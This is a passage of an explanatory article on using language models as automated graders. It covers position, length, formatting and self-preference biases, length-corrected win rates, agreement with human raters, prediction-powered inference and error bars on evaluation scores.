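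Good rubrics also take a long time to write. Writing a *ClinConsensus* case with its rubric took a physician 8 to 16 hours, or nearly 30,000 hours for the whole set, before review. Experts have also written weighted rubrics for other professions, in tests such as ProfBench and PRBench. A language model can write the criteria much faster, but the grader may become less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a study in which rubrics that a model wrote without special care cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a test of graders.

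### The bias experiments of 2023

Much of what evaluators know about graders' biases comes from experiments that Zheng and colleagues ran on three graders, all now obsolete. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Each grader judged every pair in both orders. A grader that ignored position would have given the same verdict for both orders.

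One study tested whether graders favor longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded the items without adding information, and the researchers inserted the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A grader failed if it rated the padded answer above the original.

| Grader | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Fooled by padding |
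|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |

The order test was deliberately hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Renaming the assistants in the instruction raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so the model had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

GPT-4 also made surprising mistakes when grading mathematics. It judged ten questions twice, once with the answers in each order, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 verdicts. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to reason step by step first cut the errors to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut them to 3. A grader that can solve the problem can write the reference itself before it sees the answers, so a person doesn't always need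 to write one.

To handle position bias, Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict reversed. This doubles the number of grader calls. Choosing the order at random needs only one call per pair, and the bias roughly averages out over many prompts. Zheng and colleagues also added three worked examples to the instruction, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They didn't adopt the examples, because a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate.

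### How the repairs work on newer graders

Soumik tested nine ways of instructing graders, using five models released in 2024 and 2025. Position bias had almost disappeared on pairs of identical answers, where no grader favoured one position by more than 4 percentage points. But order still affected verdicts on real pairs. When the graders judged 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and Soumik counted any change of verdict as a tie, the share of ties rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the grader.

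Other graders do much worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped. A grader choosing at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so these graders must often have chosen by position.

Judging each pair with its answers in both orders helped some graders on the MT-Bench pairs but hurt all five on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The table shows how often each grader chose the better answer.

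| Grader | Plain instruction | Both orders | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

The losses range from 1.5 to 11.1 points, and Soumik's scoring of ties explains much of them. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so a tie always counts as a mistake. If a grader picks the better answer in one order and the worse one in the other, the result is a tie and is marked wrong, whereas a single call would be right half the time. In the MT-Bench sample, people had called 24% of the pairs ties, so a tie was often correct.

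Judging each pair of answers in both orders is sensible for comparing two models' win rates over many prompts. If the verdict reverses when the order is swapped, the pair is scored as a tie. Counting that tie as half a win contributes on average what a single call in random order would, with less noise. Judging both orders is a poor choice when the evaluator needs the right verdict on each pair, for example to decide which of two medical answers to show a patient, because a tie doesn't identify the better answer.

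Asking the grader to reason before judging was the safest fix, because it never lowered accuracy on LLMBar and raised Claude's by 13 points. On MT-Bench, the best method combined reasoning, a general five-part rubric and judging the answers in both orders. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest of any combination, but made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The same method cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume that a fix that worked for one grader or set of prompts will work for another.

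Formatting had a larger effect than position or length. Soumik presented the same content as plain paragraphs and in Markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold text). On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, three other graders scored between 0.40 and 0.72, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four graders that favoured it chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to show what people prefer, but the gap is wide. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before grading or telling the grader to ignore formatting.

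Soumik measured length preference using 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a version padded with filler to nearly three times the length. A positive score means the grader favoured the longer version.

| Grader | Plain instruction | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
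| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With the plain instruction, Claude leaned towards the shorter answer and the Llama and Gemini models towards the longer one, so an evaluator can't assume that every grader rewards length. Claude's score amounts to only six pairs out of 50, so it may have had no preference. GPT-4o's score changed from neutral to clearly positive when Soumik asked for reasoning, although this also made it slightly more accurate on LLMBar. Because a change that fixes one fault can create another, the evaluator should measure length preference again after every change to the instruction.

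### Graders that favour their relatives

A grader may favour its own answers or those of its model family, meaning models from the same developer that share a design. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to call it bias. Such bias is hard to identify because a strong model's answers may actually be better.

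*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can check. It measures how often a grader marks a criterion as met when the answer failed it. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate grader on those problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares small error rates. On tests of simpler instructions such as "no commas", most of the twelve graders also made this mistake more often with their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

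Pombal and colleagues also tested graders on HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, by comparing each grader with the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for how lenient each grader was in general, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The true effects may be larger, because the five voting models came from the same families as most of the graders. Among the formats they compared, self-preference was worst in pairwise comparisons, probably because a grader can recognize its own answer more easily next to another model's.

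In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chose that answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself.

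This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured in repeating four earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But on AlpacaEval prompts, for example, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the control. Pombal and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is also hard to explain by guessing, because they compared it with GPT-5's errors on other models' code, and the gap persisted on most difficulty levels.

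Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favour answers from related models, rather than their own answers. They kept the answers the same and changed the grader. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of about 7.6 points. All four families showed an effect, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is less reliable, because the answers differ in quality. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's the worst.

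Graders may prefer answers from related models partly because those answers are more familiar. A language model can calculate how predictable a text is to it, and answers from related models were more predictable to the graders. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference.

The average effect, 6.7 points, would matter in a close comparison, since the typical gap between adjacent models in one snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten was about 1.1 points. An evaluator can choose a grader unrelated to any of the models being compared, or use several graders and exclude each one's judgments of models from its own family. A majority vote alone helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained even with graders from five model families.

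### Taking length out of the score

AlpacaEval already randomized the order of the answers but at first did not correct for length, because people in its data also preferred longer answers. Once the test had a public ranking, longer answers became an easy way to raise a model's rank. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

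Their method is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. It adds up several influences and converts the total t into a probability with the formula logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A total of zero gives 50%. For model m, baseline b and prompt x,

P(m wins) = logistic( model term + length term + prompt term )

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is how much better the evaluated model is than the baseline in general.
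- The length term is φ · tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The coefficient φ is how strongly length affects this model's results. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so another 500 words make little difference once an answer is already much longer.
- The prompt term, (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x, allows for prompts on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. Here γ_x describes the prompt, and the ψ values describe how much each model is affected.

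Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x for each of the 805 prompts using all the models on the ranking. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities:

corrected win rate = 100 · E[ logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

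Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a φ of 0.9. On an average prompt, where the prompt term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.9 × tanh(1), or about 0.69. The total is 0.49, which gives a 62% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the model was winning only because it wrote more.

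As with the uncorrected win rate, a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and if one model gets 60% against another, the other gets 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons with concise answers and 64.3% with verbose ones. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It was less complete for an older GPT-4, whose corrected win rate still went from 21.6% to 33.8%. That model's normal answers were only a little over half as long as the baseline's. With those answers, the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places in the ranking.

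### When length is a merit

A longer answer can be better because it contains more. Soumik gave five graders 25 pairs of answers, each pairing a complete answer with the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The graders chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. That preference was correct, and treating it as a bias would penalize the better answer.

The regression can't distinguish the two cases. It estimates φ by checking whether a model wins more often on the prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's. That pattern would appear if the model padded some answers and the grader favored padding, but also if the model wrote more only when it had more information to give. The correction attributes the pattern to length in both cases.

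GPT-4 Turbo's results are weak evidence of this. After the correction, asking for detail raised its win rate by only 1.6 points, but asking for concise answers still lowered it by 8.1. One explanation is that the extra detail was mostly padding while the concise answers left out things readers needed. Another is that the formula doesn't fully remove the penalty for short answers. The win rates alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

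The correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut a model's answers short on the prompts it handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and removes them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues limit how large φ can get, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

An evaluator can publish the win rate with and without the length correction, along with the average length of the answers. If the correction changes which model wins, someone has to read a sample of the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful. If the product needs short answers, it's simpler to state a word limit in every prompt. The grader then compares answers of similar length, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how the models would have compared without the length difference.

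## Checking the automated grader against people

The best-known evidence for automated graders comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers. They then calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and did the same for two people.

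### What the MT-Bench figure leaves out

The headline figure excludes ties. Including them lowers it a good deal.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening questions, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Opening questions, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up questions, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up questions, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

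GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another in every row, which supports that part of the claim. But the "over 80%" figure covers only comparisons in which both judges named a winner, which were 859 of the 1,343 on the opening questions. Reversed verdicts counted as ties, so leaving out ties also removes the cases in which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts.

Leaving out ties can make a poor grader look good. On about 3,000 votes from Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time when ties were left out, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time, Claude 53% and GPT-3.5 54%. Claude and GPT-3.5 had reversed their verdicts so often that leaving out ties left far fewer to compare. An evaluator who reports agreement without ties should also report how many comparisons remain.

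Many of the comparisons were also easy. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which won about 2% of its coding comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A developer comparing two slightly different versions of a model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A on every pair. Two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a grader that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. If two people agree 81% of the time, a grader that always picks the majority's choice would match individual votes between 81% and 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the questions. GPT-4's 85%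 agreement with people is a good result, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person.

Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from theirs. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably overlooked a mistake, and others may have been swayed by a fluent explanation. An evaluator should hide the grader's verdicts until people have voted, so that the two sets of verdicts stay independent.

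### Agreement beyond chance

Judges who both favour the same verdict will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each verdict. κ is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports the agreement (κ) between a grader and one native speaker per language on roughly 100 comparisons in each of three languages. κ was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither called a tie, the grader and the speaker chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The researchers conclude that the grader and the speakers disagree only about what counts as a tie. This slightly overstates the agreement, because they chose opposite winners in the other 7% to 12% of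 those comparisons. With only one speaker per language, the study also can't show whether a second speaker would have agreed with the first more often than the grader did.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compares two versions of a Korean chatbot that explains health check-up results. One version sends each question to a single specialized program, and the other sends it to several and merges their answers. Two quality-assurance employees at the chatbot's maker chose the better answer to each of 120 questions, without knowing which version had produced it. They agreed on 110 questions, or 91.7%. Each preferred the merged answers about two thirds of the time, so they would agree on about 56% of questions by chance, which gives a κ of 0.81.

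Four current graders scored the same answers against a rubric, and Kim and colleagues took the higher-scoring answer as each grader's choice.

| Judge | Agreement with employee 1 | Agreement with employee 2 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other employee | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2% | 89.2% | 0.64–0.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80.0% | 78.3% | 0.51–0.56 |
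| Solar Pro 4 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 0.36–0.40 |

All four graders agreed with the employees less often than the employees agreed with each other, and Kim and colleagues recommend using graders to complement people rather than replace them. Claude's gap was only two questions out of 120, though, which is not evidence of a real difference. The procedure may explain part of the other graders' gaps, because the employees saw the two answers side by side while the graders mostly scored them one at a time. Gemini gave both answers the same total on 46 questions, and the researchers had to ask it again to choose one. GPT-6 Sol agreed with the employees only 59% to 65% of the time on questions where it needed this second call, compared with 82% on the rest.

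κ can also be low because a test contains too few hard cases. Claude and Gemini gave the same score for medical safety on 89.6% of 240 answers, but κ was only 0.47. (Kim and colleagues seem to use a version of κ here that gives partial credit for near misses.) Most answers got the same safety score, so the graders had few chances to show that they could tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. To find out, an evaluator has to add some dangerous answers to the check on purpose.

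### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on models

The four graders differed a lot on individual questions but reached nearly the same overall result. They chose the second version of the chatbot on 65% to 72% of the questions, and the employees chose it on 67% and 68%. Even Solar Pro 4, whose choices differed from people's on about a quarter of the questions, would have led the company to the same decision.

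This happens when a grader's mistakes fall evenly on both sides. If people prefer a model's answers with probability w, and the grader matches their verdict with probability a whichever model wins, then

grader's win rate = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

With a = 75% and w = 60%, the grader's reported win rate is 55%. The better model still wins, but its lead is half as large. On MT-Bench, the automated graders' win rates closely followed people's, although the graders disagreed with people on many individual comparisons.

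Mistakes that all favour one model are much worse. Suppose people give a model a win rate of 45%, and a grader agrees with them on 85% of comparisons but errs in the model's favour on all the rest. The grader reports a win rate of 60% and picks the wrong model, even though it agrees with people as often as MT-Bench's grader did. A bias towards long answers or towards models related to the grader can cause this kind of error, because one model usually benefits more from the bias. An evaluator who wants to rank models should therefore compare the grader's win rates for those models with people's, and check which model the disagreements favour as well as how many there are.

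Even that comparison can't reveal a bias that people and graders share. The health chatbot's second version wrote answers about a third longer than the first's. On the 22 questions where the two answers had similar lengths, one employee preferred the second version 59% of the time and the other 50%. That is too few questions to be conclusive, but length may partly explain why both people and graders liked the second version. The two versions also made serious errors at similar rates, 15.0% and 13.3% of answers, and none of the graders found a significant difference in medical safety. The employees had no clinical training, so their agreement with a grader doesn't show that either would notice bad medical advice.

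### The right order at the wrong level

A grader that scores answers one at a time can rank them correctly and still score them too high. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, used GPT-4o mini to score open-ended answers from small models out of ten. To check the grader, they both scored 100 of the answers without seeing its scores. The grader's ranking correlated with their average rating at 0.79, compared with 0.73 between their own two sets of ratings. But the grader's scores were about 1.6 points higher than theirs on average.

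The grader correlates slightly better with the average of the two people's ratings than the two people do with each other, mostly because an average contains less random error than a single rating. Its correlation with just one of the raters would probably be about 0.73, the same as theirs with each other, which is still a good result for a cheap grader.

The grader's extra 1.6 points don't affect a comparison between two models, as long as it overrates both by the same amount. But they matter a lot if a company has decided to release a chatbot once it averages 7 out of 10, because people might give that chatbot only 5.4.

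Ahmed and Elafifi chose their 100 answers to cover the full range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get, since nearly anyone can tell a 2 from a 9. They mainly wanted to know whether picking the most typical of several answers improves quality. The gain was at most 0.3 points on open-ended prompts, and they acknowledge that their check covers a much wider range of quality than the answers they compared. An evaluator who needs to detect small differences should check the grader on answers that differ only slightly in quality.

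### A harder task: judging research proposals

Most people can tell fairly quickly whether they would send a draft email, but it may take someone months of work on a research proposal to find out whether it is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested graders on this harder task, using proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them, with four researchers for each question. At first the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgement, researchers from outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

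For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate how well people do on these pairs, they compared that researcher's choice with the scores of the other researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with that researcher. The scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, ignoring ties. This figure measures agreement on the clearest cases, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers agree in general.

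A model that is good at most other tasks isn't necessarily a good grader. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the confident researcher on 60% of pairs when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 41% or higher, all within the range that guessing would produce on 92 pairs.

One cause of the failures could affect chat evaluations too. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, but the models often judged proposals on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. That gain is only about three pairs, but it fits the models' written explanations.

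A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might agree more with each other, and web searches might help the models. The result is a reason not to assume that a grader that agrees with people about chat will also agree with experts about work in their field, but it isn't evidence that graders are bad at judging chat.

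### Correcting the score with a few human verdicts

Evaluators can also use human verdicts to correct a grader's score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for this. The grader judges responses to many prompts, and the evaluator uses human verdicts on a few of them to estimate how far off the grader is.

Suppose a grader gives a model a 62% win rate over its baseline on 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, where people also judge the answers, the grader gives the model 61% and people give it 55%. The grader seems to overstate the win rate by six points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

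How precise this estimate is depends on how often the grader and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 200 prompts:

| | Grader: win | Grader: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: win | 96 | 14 | 110 |
| People: loss | 26 | 64 | 90 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

Write H for people's verdict on a prompt and G for the grader's, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. There are n = 200 prompts with both verdicts and N = 2,000 with only the grader's. The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change from one random sample of prompts to another:

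people alone: Var(H)/n = 0.2475/200

simple correction: Var(H − G)/n + Var(G)/N = 0.1964/200 + 0.2379/2,000

The simple correction lowers the variance by a factor of about 1.1, so combining 2,000 automated verdicts with the 200 human ones is about as precise as using 225 human verdicts alone. The gain is small because the correction subtracts the grader's verdict in full on each of the 200 prompts, including those it got wrong. If disagreement rose above about 23%, the 200 human verdicts alone would give a more precise estimate.

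The optimally weighted version, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe in *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the grader's verdicts by a number λ:

estimate = average of H − λ · (average of G on the 200 − average of G on the 2,000)

variance = Var(H − λG)/n + λ² · Var(G)/N

best λ = Cov(H, G) / [ (1 + n/N) · Var(G) ]

The covariance Cov(H, G) measures how much the two verdicts vary together. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human verdicts. In the example, the best λ is about 0.55, and the estimate becomes 55 + 0.55 × (62 − 61), or about 55.6%. Its variance is lower than that of the human-only estimate by a factor of about 1.5, so the 200 human verdicts combined with the grader are as precise as about 295 human verdicts alone.

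With the best λ, the variance simplifies to

Var(H) · [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of verdict, about 0.6 here. More automated verdicts shrink only the second term, which is already small. Even an unlimited number would cut the variance by only another 5%, while 50 more human verdicts would cut it by 19%. Once the grader has judged several times as many prompts as people have, an evaluator with money left should usually spend it on people.

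The method works only if the 200 prompts are drawn at random from the same mix as the 2,000. If people judge only coding prompts, the correction may be wrong for everything else. The evaluator also needs human verdicts for each model, because a grader that scores one model six points too high may score another accurately or too low. And the correction moves the score towards what these particular people would say, so if they like flattery, a model that flatters will get a higher corrected score.

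### How much a weak grader can save

Evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

In the basic case, each answer is either right or wrong, and the human label is always correct. A grader is "no more accurate" than the model if its verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers are. The limit holds even with unlimited free verdicts from a grader that does better than chance. With unlimited verdicts, the formula above gives a saving of 1/(1 − ρ²), so the maximum saving depends on how large ρ can be.

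If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a grader's verdicts are also correct 80% of the time, the grader is most useful when it catches every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejections of right ones. Out of 100 answers, it then rejects the 20 wrong ones and 20 of the 80 right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, ρ², is 0.375, and each human label is worth 1.6 labels used without the grader. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on right and wrong answers, each label is worth only about 1.4. The best-case value approaches 2 as the accuracy of the model and grader approaches 100%, but never reaches it. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings in human labels were smaller than the theoretical limit.

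The limit no longer applies if the grader is more accurate than the model being tested. A grader that judged the same answers correctly 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would make each human label as informative as about 3.7 labels used without the grader. Checking an answer can be easier than writing one, especially with a good rubric or reference answer, so a weaker model may still grade more accurately than the tested model answers.

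The theorem doesn't carry over directly to win rates, because a win rate isn't an accuracy and a comparison may have no single right verdict. The formula with ρ still applies, so a grader that correlates with people at 0.6 can make a set of human verdicts at most as informative as a set about 1.6 times as large, however strong a model the grader is.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All these checks treat a person's verdict as the one the grader should have given, but some questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, someone could reasonably say yes or no when asked whether a draft email to the manager is "too blunt", depending on what the office is like. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A single person may accept both verdicts, which distinguishes indeterminacy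 from carelessness and from disagreements in which each side thinks the other is wrong.

Most checks make people choose one verdict even for borderline drafts, which can lead an evaluator to pick the worse grader. Suppose 50 of 100 drafts have a clear answer and 50 are borderline, and people call 80% of the borderline ones "fine". One grader is right on every clear draft but calls only 20% of the borderline ones "fine". Another gets five clear drafts wrong but calls 80% of the borderline ones "fine", as people do. If each grader's choices on the borderline drafts are otherwise independent of people's, the first agrees with people on 66 drafts on average and the second on 79, so the second looks much better even though only it made mistakes on the clear drafts.

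Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. An evaluator can then check whether the grader's verdict is among them, and both graders would get full marks on the borderline drafts. In their comparison of the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, graders chosen using people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all the verdicts people considered reasonable.

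*TASTE* takes the opposite approach and removes disagreement. Discussion and filtering make it a cleaner test of whether a model can recognize a clear difference in quality, but they leave out the proposals on which good researchers differ. That suits a test of research judgement better than a test of a chatbot that serves people with different tastes. For the chatbot, an evaluator could ask many people about each answer and check whether the grader's confidence matches how they split. If people split 60 to 40, a grader that is 95% confident is overconfident, even if it picks the majority's favourite. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 verdicts per answer, found that graders tracked human ratings less well on answers that divided people.

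### When to use people, graders or both

A developer who tests several versions of a model a day practically has to use an automated grader, and that is usually enough. A mistaken verdict on one version does little harm, and the developer can test again the next day. Collecting 100 or 200 human verdicts on answers from similar versions is worthwhile before relying on the grader. If the grader agrees with people on 80% of 100 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a small check will catch a bad grader but won't show which of two decent ones is better. The developer should repeat the check after changing the grader or its instructions, or when new models write very differently from the old ones.

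For a decision that is harder to reverse, such as which model to release, it makes sense to combine the automated grader with human verdicts. At four minutes each, 200 human verdicts take about 13 hours, which is worth spending to avoid releasing the wrong model. People can also review the comparisons on which several graders disagree, since mistakes are likely there. The evaluator should keep those comparisons separate from the random sample used to correct the score, because a sample of hard cases would overstate the grader's error rate.

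If a wrong answer could hurt someone, the judges need to know enough to recognize it, and they need to be asked about safety as well as preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) collected clinicians' choices between pairs of answers, along with their ratings of each answer for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. Models that ranked high on the choices still had substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures. Surface features of the answers explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than differences in safety did. A grader that predicted those preferences perfectly would therefore also rank models with these failures highly. The study recommends reporting the rate of safety failures separately from preference. A hospital could use a grader to flag suspicious answers, but clinicians would still have to check a random sample of the answers it passed, since those are the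 ones that would reach a patient.

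## Turning verdicts into a score with error bars

A win rate measured on 80 prompts would probably be different on another 80, even if the judge made no mistakes. An error bar is a range around the score that shows how large such differences are likely to be.

### The error in one win rate

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let p be the model's true win rate over all the requests in question. A verdict misses p by 1 − p when the model wins and by p when it loses. The average squared miss, or variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

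standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n )

For a model that wins half its comparisons, the formula gives:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 5.6 points | 39% to 61% |
| Arena-Hard, first version | 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points | 47% to 53% |

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If an evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

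*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the error bar reflects how much the score would vary with a different draw. The error bar doesn't account for bias from a prompt set with the wrong mix of requests.

The usual interval is too narrow for small question sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model wins all of its 20 comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would make a true win rate of 100% certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%.

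A narrow error bar can also make a grader's bias look like a real difference between models. Suppose people would call two models equal, but an automated grader gives the first one 52%. On 500 prompts, that 2-point lead is smaller than the standard error. On 10,000 prompts the standard error is half a point, so the same lead is four standard errors and looks conclusive. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw grader scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the grader's agreement with people was "almost perfect".

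Arawjo proposes correcting the scores with a sample of human verdicts, using prediction-powered inference. As a rule of thumb, the grader is worth using only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is at least 0.4. The invented grader with a correlation of about 0.6 falls just short, since its squared correlation is about 0.36.

### Two models, the same prompts

Suppose two models each win about half their comparisons with the same baseline on 500 prompts. If they had answered different prompts, the variances would add up and the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 3.2 points. On the same prompts, a request that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other too, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other:

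Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

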